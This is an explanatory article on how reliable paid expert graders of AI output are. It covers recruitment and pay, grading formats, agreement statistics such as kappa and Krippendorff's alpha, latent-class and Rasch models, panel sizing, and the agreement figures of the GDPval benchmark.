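# Reliability and Bias of Paid Expert Graders in AI Evaluations

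## Who the graders are and what they are asked to judge

An AI evaluation tests how well a system does some kind of work. Many evaluations have an answer key, so a program can count the system's correct answers. When there is no key, as with a legal memo, a treatment plan or a long mathematical proof, the developer or institute that wants a score pays expert graders, people from the relevant profession, to read and judge the output. Usually one to five graders judge each item, and the evaluation's organisers turn their verdicts into a score for the model.

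Expert graders make mistakes, and only some of those mistakes cancel out across a panel. Researchers look for these mistakes by comparing graders with one another, running experiments on graders, auditing test material that experts had approved and, in a few fields, waiting for an event that shows who was right.

### Work without an answer key

A program can grade an answer when someone can state beforehand what would count as correct, as with a sum or with code that has to pass a set of tests. A memo on whether a dismissed employee can still sue has no single correct wording, and a lawyer could state every rule accurately but still serve the client badly by leaving out the filing deadline. Software can verify proofs written in a formal language, but mathematicians mostly write theirs in prose, which a person has to read.

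*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a review of how computational linguists use human judges, notes that automatic metrics work poorly on long text, which has no reference answer to compare against. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues), OpenAI's benchmark of knowledge work from 44 occupations, uses expert comparison for much the same reason.

An AI model can also do the grading, and half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read in full used one. Somebody then has to check the automated grader, usually by comparing its verdicts with human ones, so any flaws in the human verdicts also affect the check.

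### How graders are recruited and what they earn

Professionals mostly get grading work through labour platforms, which recruit specialists and place them on projects for AI developers. Mercor, in San Francisco, hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal report. Scale AI, a competitor, claims experts in more than 370 fields on its recruiting page, *Expert AI Training Data*. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*.

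Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*, reports that people who apply to Mercor are interviewed by an AI system about their own field, and that Mercor staff then review the interview. The company claims to accept 1% to 2% of its talent pool, though the news site Bianet also relays complaints from rejected PhD holders who could see no pattern in who was accepted. Individual projects add their own requirements, typically four or five years of practice. These steps select for knowledge of a field, but an interview gives little evidence of whether a dermatologist, for example, will notice the one wrong dose in a fluent two-page answer.

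By Mercor's own figures, its average pay rose during 2026 from $86 an hour in January (Angelo's article) to more than $95 (Mercor's site) and then $111 in September (*Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a report by the Swedish business publication Dagens PS). The Dagens PS report puts ordinary AI trainers at about $31 an hour. Rates also depend heavily on the platform, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which uses public job postings collected over the four weeks to 4 December 2026.

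| Field | Mercor's advertised range (Dagens PS) | Lowest and highest platform median (AITraining.jobs) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | $110–250 | $37–180 |
| Law | $60–150 | $20–141 |
| Finance | $60–180 | $18–180 |
| Software | not given | $30–110 |

Individual offers can be higher, such as the $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney that PYMNTS mentions, citing Bloomberg. Rates vary partly because platforms hire in different countries. These are also advertised rates, and they cover writing test questions and other training work as well as grading, so they are not evidence that a more expensive panel grades better.

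Pay rates help explain why panels stay small. Mercor's *Business Domain Expert*, a posting for a one-time grading study, seeks 25 people at $60 to $80 an hour for up to 13 hours each. Each expert first solves a task from accounting, marketing, human resources or administration, then judges five model outputs for it. If everyone worked the full 13 hours at the top rate, the experts' time would cost $26,000 for 125 judgments, or $208 each. Getting a second opinion on every output would double the cost.

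### One item, from task to published score

Suppose a developer wants to know how well its model writes memos on employment law. A practising lawyer writes a task in which a client lost her job on a given date and asks whether she can still sue. If the lawyer forgets to say where the client worked, the question has no definite answer, and the omission affects every later step. In GDPval, the graders rated about 8% of the tasks as underspecified. A clear task can still be a poor sample of the work. The software engineer Spurthi Tallam, in an opinion article for the Hindustan Times, points out that a set of routine requests tests something different from a set of difficult edge cases.

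The model then writes the memo. It would write a somewhat different one on a second run, so a single memo may be better or worse than the model's average. A file that fails to open counts against the model even if the reasoning in it is sound.

Next, staff remove the model's name so that graders' opinions of the company do not affect their judgments. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that experts may still have recognised some outputs, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally named itself.

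Graders need expertise in the specific subject, which a tax lawyer may lack for employment claims, but they should not have helped write the tasks, because they would then know too much about them. Mercor excludes from its grading study anyone who has worked on the project that supplied the material. Academic practice is looser. Mei and colleagues found that 13% of the papers that gave any details about their graders had used their own authors.

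Each lawyer on the panel reads the memo and gives a verdict. She may skim the memo, misremember the law, or hand the job to a chatbot. Mercor forbids using a chatbot, but some of its contractors have done so, a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal. The lawyer may also be judging something different from her colleagues. Tallam, for example, imagines a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are right, and another fails it because a citizen who followed it would miss the deadline.

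The evaluation's organisers then combine the verdicts. Among the papers that explained how they settled disagreements, 38% used a majority vote, 24% averaged the verdicts and 17% had the graders reach a consensus. Voting is simple, but the result doesn't show whether the panel was unanimous or split two to one, and a split may be the only sign that the task was ambiguous.

Finally, the developer averages the results over all the tasks and publishes a figure, such as a 71% pass rate for the model's memos. Readers need the number of memos and a margin of error to tell whether a rival model that scored 68% is actually worse, but only about one in ten papers in the same review gave a standard error, a standard deviation or a confidence interval.

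### Three grading formats

In a pairwise comparison, a lawyer reads two memos on the same case and says which is better. The format's main attraction is that a strict grader and a lenient one can easily give the same answer. But the answer doesn't show whether either memo is fit to send to a client.

A lawyer using a numerical score might give memo A 72 out of 100. This score indicates the memo's level of quality if graders use the scale the same way, but often they don't. The same memo might get a 72 from one lawyer and an 85 from another.

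A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points. For this memo, it might give two points for naming the right statute, three for stating the deadline and one for telling the client what to do next. A memo that omits only the deadline would then get three points out of six. Rubrics leave less room for personal taste, but they also fix in advance what can count. If the rubric's author forgets to include the deadline, graders who follow the rubric can't penalise a memo for omitting it.

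Many evaluations mix formats. Angelo describes Mercor's contractors as grading with detailed rubrics, but the experts in the company's study of business experts get neither a rubric nor a model answer. They rank five outputs without ties, which yields ten pairwise comparisons, then score each output from 0 to 100 and cite passages in support. "Your professional judgment is the measurement," according to the Mercor posting. No format dominated the literature that Mei and colleagues reviewed: 26% of papers used a yes-or-no verdict, 22% pairwise comparison, 22% a scale with verbal labels such as "poor" and "excellent", and 21% a purely numerical scale.

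### How a panel can agree and be wrong

Suppose, in the memo example, that the legislature has recently cut the time limit for such claims from three years to two, but the model's memo gives the client three years. Five employment lawyers grade the memo, and all of them pass it because they remember the old rule.

The ground truth is the correct verdict on an item, established independently of the graders being studied. For this memo it is a fail, as the current statute confirms. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth, and on this memo it is zero out of five. Reliability is the extent to which grades stay the same when the grader or the occasion changes. On this memo it is perfect, because swapping any of the five lawyers for another would not change the grade. Tallam's article in the Hindustan Times describes the same case, in which five people share a misunderstanding,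 agree completely and are all mistaken.

The lawyers' error is a systematic bias. They all err in the same direction, so a larger panel does not remove it, though it would reduce the effect of chance errors. If each grader were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority of three would be right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. Those gains depend on independence, so five or even fifty lawyers who learned the same outdated rule are no more reliable on this question than one.

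Severity is a grader's consistent tendency to mark lower or higher than others. A lawyer who takes ten points off every memo doesn't distort a comparison between two models if she grades both. If she grades only one, that model scores ten points lower because of who graded it. A panel that mixes strict and lenient graders partly offsets this, but a panel drawn from one unusually strict firm does not.

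In this example, somebody can look up the answer. For most memos and treatment plans, no independent verdict is available, so researchers can't measure the graders' accuracy, but they can easily measure whether the graders agree.

### What published studies disclose about their graders

Many papers omit basic details about their human evaluations. Mei and colleagues started from 9,172 papers at the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025, filtered them by keyword and with AI models, and drew a sample from 2024 and 2025. Five people then read the sampled papers, 284 of which had humans evaluate long-form text. Only 46% of the 284 gave a figure for agreement between graders. Some used a single grader, so agreement could not be measured, but the share was still only 51% among papers with more than one. About 30% explained how disagreements were resolved, 35% named the recruitment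 platform and 29% mentioned pay. Studies most often used three graders in total, and in none had the researchers calculated in advance how many items they would need to detect a difference.

The reviewers gave credit for any information at all, so their percentages, if anything, overstate how much the field reports. The percentages are also inexact. In the final training round, the three assistant readers matched the lead authors' consensus on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level) of 0.51. Elsewhere, in a passage offered as a model of good reporting, the paper gives 73% and 0.54 for the same kind of question. The survey is not limited to expert graders. Of the papers that described their graders, half had recruited people whom the authors called domain experts, and 31% had recruited students. Some papers may also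 have calculated figures that they did not report.

Earlier counts were lower. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, cite a review in which 18% of 135 papers reported agreement, and *LongEval* (2023) found it in 12 of 44 papers on long summaries. The three reviews chose their papers differently, so selection may explain part of the rise from 18% to 46%. Mei and colleagues saw little change in what papers disclosed between 2023 and 2025. Tallam infers that commercial claims must be even less transparent, which is plausible, but Mei and colleagues reviewed only academic papers. Reporting was not noticeably better in the papers they reviewed that used human grades to check an automated grader, where a faulty standard does the most damage.

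## What can be calculated from the grades alone

When several people have graded the same items, researchers who don't know which grades are correct can still measure how closely the graders agree, estimate how strict each one is and work out how many graders a project needs. They can also estimate accuracy, but only by making an assumption about the graders' mistakes that they may be unable to check from the grades.

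### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. If two lawyers grade the same 100 memos, and both pass 45, both fail another 45 and disagree on the other 10, their agreement is 90%. Some of that is luck, since two lawyers who tossed a coin for every memo would still agree on about half of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

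Here A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected if each lawyer kept her own pass rate but assigned passes at random. Both lawyers pass half the memos, so C is 0.5 × 0.5 for two passes plus 0.5 × 0.5 for two fails, or 0.5. Kappa is then (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the lawyers achieved 80% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Plain kappa works for two graders and treats every disagreement as equally serious. That doesn't suit a five-point scale, on which a 4 against a 5 matters less than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa therefore penalises each disagreement by its distance on the scale. Krippendorff's alpha is more general and starts from disagreement:

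alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

To find the expected disagreement in the example, an analyst pools all 200 verdicts, 100 passes and 100 fails, and calculates how often two drawn at random would differ, which is 50.25% of the time. The lawyers actually differed on 10%, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.5025, or 0.80 again. For numerical scores, the analyst can use the squared difference between two scores instead of whether they differ. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, recommends alpha for untidy data because it works with any number of graders and when some grades are missing.

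The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numerical scores. It divides the variation in the scores into parts and reports the share that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + severity variance + error variance)

Suppose one lawyer scores three memos 60, 70 and 80, and a second scores them 70, 80 and 90. The second lawyer is consistently 10 points more lenient, but both rank the memos identically. A standard analysis of variance gives an item variance of 100, a severity variance of 50 and an error variance of zero, so the ICC is 100/150, or 0.67. An analyst who needs only the ranking can drop severity from the formula, which raises the ICC to 1. Some papers report the first version and others the second, and a reader who doesn't know which one a paper used can't tell whether a low ICC comes from differences in strictness or from inconsistent grading.

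The ICC also depends on how much the items vary in quality. If a lawyer's chance errors have a variance of 100 (typically about ten points either way) and the memos' true quality has a variance of 300, her ICC is 0.75, ignoring severity. If she grades a batch of very similar memos, whose true quality has a variance of only 50, her ICC falls to 0.33 even though her errors are no larger.

All four measures can also be used to compare a grader's first grades with the grades she gives the same items some weeks later. Researchers seldom collect these second grades. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), a study of how often automated graders contradict themselves, notes that existing benchmarks of generated text have no such data for their human graders.

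### Why kappa falls when nearly everything passes

In each row of the table below, two lawyers grade 100 memos and agree on 90. Each lawyer passes five memos that the other fails, so both have the same pass rate.

| Both pass | Both fail | Split | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

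In the last row, each lawyer passes 95 memos. Two people who each passed 95% of memos at random would agree on 90.5% of them (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so the lawyers agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier use the same proportions to show why 90% agreement may mean little.

Kappa can be low even when graders agree often, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that the paradox tends to appear once one of two outcomes makes up more than 60% of cases. Many AI evaluations are already past that point, and more will pass it as models improve. If two independent graders are each right 90% of the time on both good and bad memos, they agree on 82% of memos whatever the mix. But kappa is 0.64 when half the memos are good and 0.25 when 95% are. If kappa fell from one generation of models to the next, a developer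 might conclude that the graders had become careless when only the share of good memos had changed.

One proposed remedy is Gwet's AC1, which keeps the form of kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. For two outcomes it uses 2q(1 − q), where q is the average pass rate, so chance agreement can never exceed 50%. The last row of the table has an AC1 of 0.89. The two statistics can also differ on real data. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, four pairs of clinicians judged whether patients had schizoid personality disorder and agreed in 88% to 100% of cases. Their kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1.000, and their AC1 values were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.000. Researchers often use a published scale to describe a kappa as "moderate" or "substantial", but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying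 that scale to AC1, because the two statistics aren't comparable.

AC1 is not clearly a better guide than kappa for an AI evaluation. In the last row, each lawyer failed five memos, but they never failed the same one. If the evaluation is meant to find memos that would harm a client, there is no evidence here that these lawyers can do it, and a kappa near zero reflects that better than an AC1 of 0.89. Publishing the counts is safest, because readers can then calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

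In AI work, raw agreement is often much higher than agreement corrected for chance, though chance does not always explain the whole gap. Haldar and Hockenmaier studied human verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations in which a judge prefers one of two models or declares a tie. Raw agreement was 82.7%, while Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.478. They define raw agreement as agreement with the majority of human judges. That majority may include the judge's own vote, which would make the figure higher than agreement between two separate people.

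Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 automated graders on the same benchmark and found that raw agreement with people exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. The highest kappa was 0.511, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched the human verdict 84.9% of the time. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they say is higher when labels are balanced, but the kappa formula implies that it is lower. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is 33%, and an agreement rate of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77. Most of the gap probably comes from items that the human called a tie, which the raw percentage excludes and kappa apparently includes.

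### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose two graders give pass-or-fail verdicts and agree on 71% of items, which is also the rate at which GDPval's graders agreed with one another. If both graders have the same accuracy, p, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right, with probability p², or both wrong, with probability (1 − p)². So

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

The equation has two solutions, 82.4% and 17.6%. The grades alone can't rule out the second, because graders who were right 17.6% of the time would agree with each other just as often as graders who were right 82.4% of the time. An analyst therefore has to assume that the experts are right more than half the time. On that assumption, each grader is right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three such graders is right about 92% of the time.

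Without the assumption that the graders' errors are independent, 71% agreement shows only that their average accuracy is between 14.5% and 85.5%. On the 29% of items where the two graders differ, exactly one of them is right, which adds 14.5 points to their average accuracy. On the 71% where they agree, they could both be right every time or both wrong every time. The estimate of 82% is close to the top of the range because, if errors are independent, both graders are wrong on only 3% of items.

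A modest amount of shared error makes a large difference. If one memo in ten depends on the time limit for employment claims, the lawyers who remember the old limit all misjudge those memos. On the remaining memos, each lawyer is right about 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two of these lawyers also agree on 71% of memos, but each is right on only 72% overall. A majority of three is right about 80% of the time instead of 92%, and no panel of such lawyers, however large, can exceed 90%.

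### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

With a third grader, an analyst no longer has to assume that all graders are equally accurate. The calculation does assume, for now, that errors are independent and that each grader errs equally often on good and bad memos. A grader's edge, defined as twice her accuracy minus one, is 0 if she tosses a coin and 1 if she is always right. For any two graders, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their edges.

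Suppose we have no answer key and know only that lawyers A and B agree on 74% of memos, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products of their edges, in the same order, are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of A's edge, so her edge is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The same arithmetic gives an accuracy of 80% for B and 70% for C.

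Latent-class models extend this idea. The "latent class" is the unobserved fact of whether a memo is good or bad. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a version in 1979 for estimating the error rates of clinicians, and medical researchers now use such models to assess diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. Each grader has a sensitivity, Se, the share of good memos that she passes, and a specificity, Sp, the share of bad memos that she fails. A further unknown, π, is the share of memos that are good. The probability that the first two graders pass a memo and the third fails it is

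π × Se₁ × Se₂ × (1 − Se₃) + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × Sp₃

The first term covers the case where the memo is good and the third grader is wrong, and the second covers the case where the memo is bad and the first two graders are wrong. The analyst writes an expression like this for every memo and searches for the values of π, Se and Sp that make the observed grades most probable.

A common way of searching is the expectation-maximization algorithm, which alternates between two calculations. The analyst starts with a provisional verdict on each memo, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each grader passed the apparently good memos and failed the apparently bad ones. The analyst then uses those rates to calculate a new probability that each memo is good, giving more weight to the more accurate graders. The analyst repeats both calculations, using the new probabilities to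 update the rates, until the figures barely change.

As an example of the second calculation, suppose lawyers A, B and C have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and half of all memos are good. A fails a memo that B and C pass. The probability of these grades is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.056, if the memo is good, and 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.054, if it is bad. The memo therefore has only a 51% chance of being good, although it passes a simple vote two to one.

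The data must contain enough information to determine all the unknowns. Two graders produce four combinations of verdicts, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply three independent numbers for five unknowns. Three graders supply seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough. In 1980, Hui and Walter found a method that works with two. As *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* explains, their method applies both tests in two populations with different rates of disease, and assumes that each test performs equally well in both and that the tests err independently. In an AI evaluation, the two populations could be memos from a strong model and a weak one. The assumption of equal performance would then be doubtful, because a strong model's mistakes may be harder to notice, which would lower the same lawyer's specificity for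 its memos.

The independence assumption is more likely to fail. It means that once a memo is known to be good or bad, one grader's verdict doesn't help predict another's. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) describes two reasons why this assumption often fails in medicine. Every test detects severe disease more easily than mild disease, and tests that rely on the same mechanism tend to make the same mistakes. Both reasons apply to expert graders. Every lawyer notices a missing page but few notice a subtly wrong citation, and lawyers who took the same courses learned the same rules.

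Keddie and colleagues simulated 500 patients who each took five tests, and repeated this 1,000 times for each scenario. One test resembled a bacterial culture, which seldom gives a false alarm but misses 35% of infections. The other four resembled blood tests, which in some scenarios shared errors. Analyses that wrongly assumed that the tests erred independently gave biased estimates of sensitivity and specificity, with error margins that contained the true values too rarely. Treating the culture as always correct understated the specificity of the blood tests by at least 10%. Similarly, an evaluation that scores graders against one senior expert's verdicts counts correct grades as errors whenever the expert is wrong.

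Keddie and colleagues recommend models that allow for shared errors even when the analyst only suspects them, because the extra flexibility reduces precision only slightly. But the analyst has to specify which graders might share errors with each other. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* advises deciding this beforehand, based on how the tests work. In the Keddie simulation, the culture test's errors were independent of the other tests' errors by design, but a panel of five employment lawyers may not include anyone whose errors are independent of the others'.

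The grades may not reveal the problem either. Suppose the memos that the lawyers all misjudge, one in ten, are half good and half bad, like the rest. Three such lawyers would be unanimous on 56.5% of memos. Three lawyers with independent errors and an accuracy of 82.4% would be unanimous just as often, and would produce every other combination of passes and fails as often as the first three. A latent-class model that assumes independence would fit both sets of grades perfectly and estimate an accuracy of 82% for both groups, which is ten points too high for the lawyers with the shared error.

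The two cases remain hard to tell apart even with more graders. A panel of five would be unanimous on 38% of memos in the independent case and 39% in the other, and would split four to one on 41% and 37% respectively. Distinguishing those patterns with any confidence would take more than a thousand memos.

### Separating severity from quality

A latent-class model treats a memo as simply good or bad. The many-facet Rasch model places the memos on a continuous scale of quality and the graders on a matching scale of severity. It extends a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised for school tests. In its pass-or-fail form,

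log-odds of a pass = quality of the memo − severity of the grader

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a fail. A value of 0 means a 50% chance of passing, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. A memo of quality 1 would have an 88% chance of passing with a lenient grader whose severity is −1, and a 50% chance with a strict grader whose severity is 1.

The model is most useful when different people have graded different systems. Suppose lawyer A passes 80% of model X's memos and lawyer B passes 60% of model Y's. If they have no memos in common, nobody can tell whether X is better or B is stricter. Now have both lawyers grade an additional set of memos, of which A passes 73% and B passes 50%. On the log-odds scale B is one unit more severe. Her 60% for model Y corresponds to 0.4, and adding one unit gives 1.4, or 80%. With A as its grader, Y would have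 scored about the same as X. (The calculation treats the memos within each set as equally good; the full model estimates a quality for each memo.)

For a scale with several grades, the model adds a threshold for each step, such as the point at which a 3 becomes a 4. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a version in which each grader can have their own thresholds. A lawyer who almost never gives a 5 then has a high top threshold, and her habit no longer lowers the estimated quality of the memos she graded.

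Analysts can also check how far each grader departs from the model's predictions. They take the difference between a verdict and its predicted probability, square it, and divide by the variance the model predicts. If a memo had a 90% chance of passing and the grader fails it, the result is 0.81/0.09 = 9. The average over many verdicts should be close to 1. Stanford AIMS Lab, which applies this statistic to test questions, treats values above 1.3 as noisy and values above 2 as seriously wrong. For a grader, a high average would suggest that she was skimming or that her idea of a good memo differed from her colleagues'.

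Severity in this statistical model is relative. If every lawyer on a panel became one unit stricter and every memo one unit better, the predicted grades would stay the same, so analysts usually set the panel's average severity to zero. They can therefore correct for a lawyer who is stricter than her colleagues, but can't tell whether the whole panel is too strict. The statistical model also assumes that a grader is equally strict with everything she reads. If a lawyer marks down only one AI model, perhaps because she dislikes its chatty style, analysts need to add a separate term for her reaction to it. They can estimate that term only if she grades several AI models that other people also grade.

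### How grading errors change a model's score

Even independent errors distort a published score, since good memos that fail and bad memos that pass rarely cancel exactly. If π is the share of a model's memos that are truly good, then

observed pass rate = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

If 30% of a model's memos are actually good, graders with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 will pass 90% of the good memos, which adds 27 points to the score, and 20% of the bad ones, which adds 14. The published score will be 41%. Grading more memos would narrow the margin of error around 41% but would not move the score closer to 30%.

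With these graders, a model with a true rate of 0% would score 20%, and one with a true rate of 100% would score 90%. The gap between any two models is therefore multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, here 0.7. A second model with a true rate of 50% would score 55%, so a real lead of 20 points would appear as 14. This panel overrates models with a true rate below 67% and underrates those above it.

An analyst who knows the graders' sensitivity and specificity can reverse the calculation:

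π = (observed pass rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the first model this gives (0.41 − 0.2)/0.7, or 30%. The correction also divides the margin of error by 0.7, so a margin of 5 points becomes about 7. Detecting a given difference between two models takes roughly twice as many memos as it would with perfect graders. Finding Se and Sp is the larger difficulty, because it requires either an answer key for some of the memos or a latent-class model with the assumptions described above.

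A majority vote reduces the distortion if the graders' errors are independent. A majority vote of three of these graders would then have a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.90, and would give the first model 36%.

Compression preserves the order of the models if graders make errors at the same rates for every model, but the order can change if they don't. Suppose two models each have a true rate of 30%, but the second writes so fluently that graders catch only 60% of its bad memos instead of 80%. The first scores 41% and the second 55%. In the example above, it took a real difference of 20 points to produce the same 14-point gap, and a majority vote makes this one larger. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) warns of a similar distortion from automated graders that favour their own output.

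### How many graders each item needs

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability improves when an evaluation averages the scores of several graders:

reliability of K graders = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one grader, such as her ICC. If r is 0.25, a panel of three graders has a reliability of 0.50, a panel of nine has 0.75, and reaching 0.90 would take 27. If r is 0.50, three graders are enough to reach 0.75. Halving the noise in each grader's scores with a clearer rubric or better training can therefore raise reliability more than tripling the panel. At $208 a judgment, the upper estimate for Mercor's study of business experts, nine judgments would cost $1,872 per output.

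The formula assumes that the graders' errors are independent. When graders share a bias, they agree more often, which raises r and the panel's predicted reliability without making the panel more accurate. Norman and colleagues found the same pattern in single automated graders. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs, although both noticeably favoured an answer based on whether it came first or second.

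Spearman–Brown applies to the score of a single item. A developer usually cares more about a model's average over many items, and can spend the same money on more items instead of more graders. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, gives a formula for this choice. When the same graders judge every model on every item, the error in comparing models is

error variance = I/(items) + G/(graders) + E/(items × graders)

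I measures how much each model's performance depends on the particular items, G measures how much graders favour particular models, and E is everything else. Reliability is the true variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. The table compares two ways of allocating 600 judgments per model, using invented values of 1 for the true variance, 20 for I and 40 for E.

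| Graders' leaning towards particular models (G) | 3 graders, 200 memos | 1 grader, 600 memos |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (0.3) | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Weak (0.02) | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Grading more memos improves the result less when graders are strongly biased for or against particular models, because each grader's bias carries over from memo to memo. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends a pilot study to estimate quantities such as the strength of these biases before choosing a design. To limit the effect of any one lawyer's bias, a project can employ many lawyers while still buying only one judgment per memo. Each lawyer takes a share of the tasks and grades every model's answers to them.

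### A simulation of the trade-off

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off by simulation in *Forest vs Tree*. They used existing datasets, in which several people had labelled each item, to generate artificial labels for any number of items and any number of people per item. They also generated the output of two imaginary models. Model A's labels followed the same pattern as the people's, while model B's contained added noise, so A was better by design. The researchers then varied the total number of human labels from 100 to 50,000 and the number of people per item from 1 to 500, and checked which combinations let a statistical test tell A from B.

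The best combination depended on the metric used to score the models. "Accuracy" compares a model's most frequent label for an item with the people's. "Total variation" compares the full distribution of labels, so a model does well if, for example, 60% of its labels for a comment are "toxic" and 60% of the people's are too. The table gives the smallest budget that separated the models at one level of noise, and the number of people per item that worked best with that budget.

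| Dataset | Accuracy: labels | People per item | Total variation: labels | People per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job-related tweets, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job-related tweets, third question | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

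For accuracy, one or two people per item worked best in four of the five cases. In another run, based on the toxicity data with a budget of 2,500 labels, model A came out ahead 86% of the time with one label on each of 2,500 items, 65% of the time with ten labels on each of 250, and 23% of the time with 250 labels on each of ten. More people per item produce a steadier majority, but they also make the noisy model's majority more likely to match it, and a handful of items is too few to measure either model well.

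*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), Google's summary of the work, emphasises that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. That advice fits an evaluation that aims to capture the range of opinion, but it doesn't follow for a panel of lawyers deciding whether a memo states the right deadline, because a dissenting verdict there is a mistake.

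The data also differ greatly from expert grading. The raters gave opinions about toxicity, offensiveness, safety and tweets rather than judging long answers written by models, and their labels were the standard the models had to match. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to test their recommendations on newly collected data.

A further weakness concerned the raters themselves. The simulation drew every label independently, as if nobody had rated two items, whereas real raters carry their habits from one item to the next. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this by resampling real labels in ways that kept track of who had given them. The required budgets rose. In the toxicity data, where the same people had rated comments in batches of 20, the number of labels needed to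 separate the models on accuracy went from 500 to 2,500. In the chatbot data, where 123 people had each rated all 350 conversations, the p-value for accuracy with 5,000 labels went from 0.019 to 0.045. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the models were equally good, and researchers conventionally require less than 0.05.)

Expert panels are more exposed to this problem than either dataset. If three lawyers each grade 200 memos, they produce 600 verdicts, but those verdicts reflect the habits of only three people. A margin of error calculated as if the verdicts were 600 independent opinions will be too narrow.

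## How far experts agree when they grade AI work

When two experts each choose between two verdicts on AI output, they typically agree on 70% to 80% of items, and chance could account for much of that agreement. On five-point scales, one expert's score is often a poor predictor of another's.

### GDPval

GDPval covers 44 occupations, from lawyers and nurses to concierges, in nine sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew its 1,320 tasks from their own work, and each task comes with a professional's finished product, such as a report or a slide deck. Panels graded 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation.

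Each grader came from the relevant occupation and received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The grader ranked the pieces and explained the ranking in writing. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each task, and three graders compared each result with the professional's, giving nine comparisons per task and model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

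To calculate agreement, they gave each verdict a value of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if she preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is then

1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

The agreement score counts opposite preferences as 0 and a tie against a preference as half an agreement. The average score over all pairs of graders was 70.8%. This means two graders gave identical verdicts between 42% and 71% of the time, depending on how common ties were. The estimate that each grader is right 82% of the time therefore holds only if ties were rare.

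The figure is also not corrected for chance agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and Krippendorff's alpha less suitable because their verdicts form an ordered scale, but weighted kappa and the ordinal version of alpha are designed for such scales. The correction would have mattered most for weak models. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's only 12.5% of the time, and two graders who each picked the model at random that often would agree on 78% of comparisons, ignoring ties. For GPT-5, which won 39% of the time, they would agree on 52%. The researchers found the highest agreement for the least capable models, which they attribute to weak work being easier to tell apart from a professional's. Chance agreement would produce the same pattern even if graders found every model equally hard to judge.

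The imperfect blinding may also have raised agreement. The researchers removed model names from filenames but didn't change the style or content of the work. Graders who recognised AI work and shared an opinion of it would agree more often without grading more accurately.

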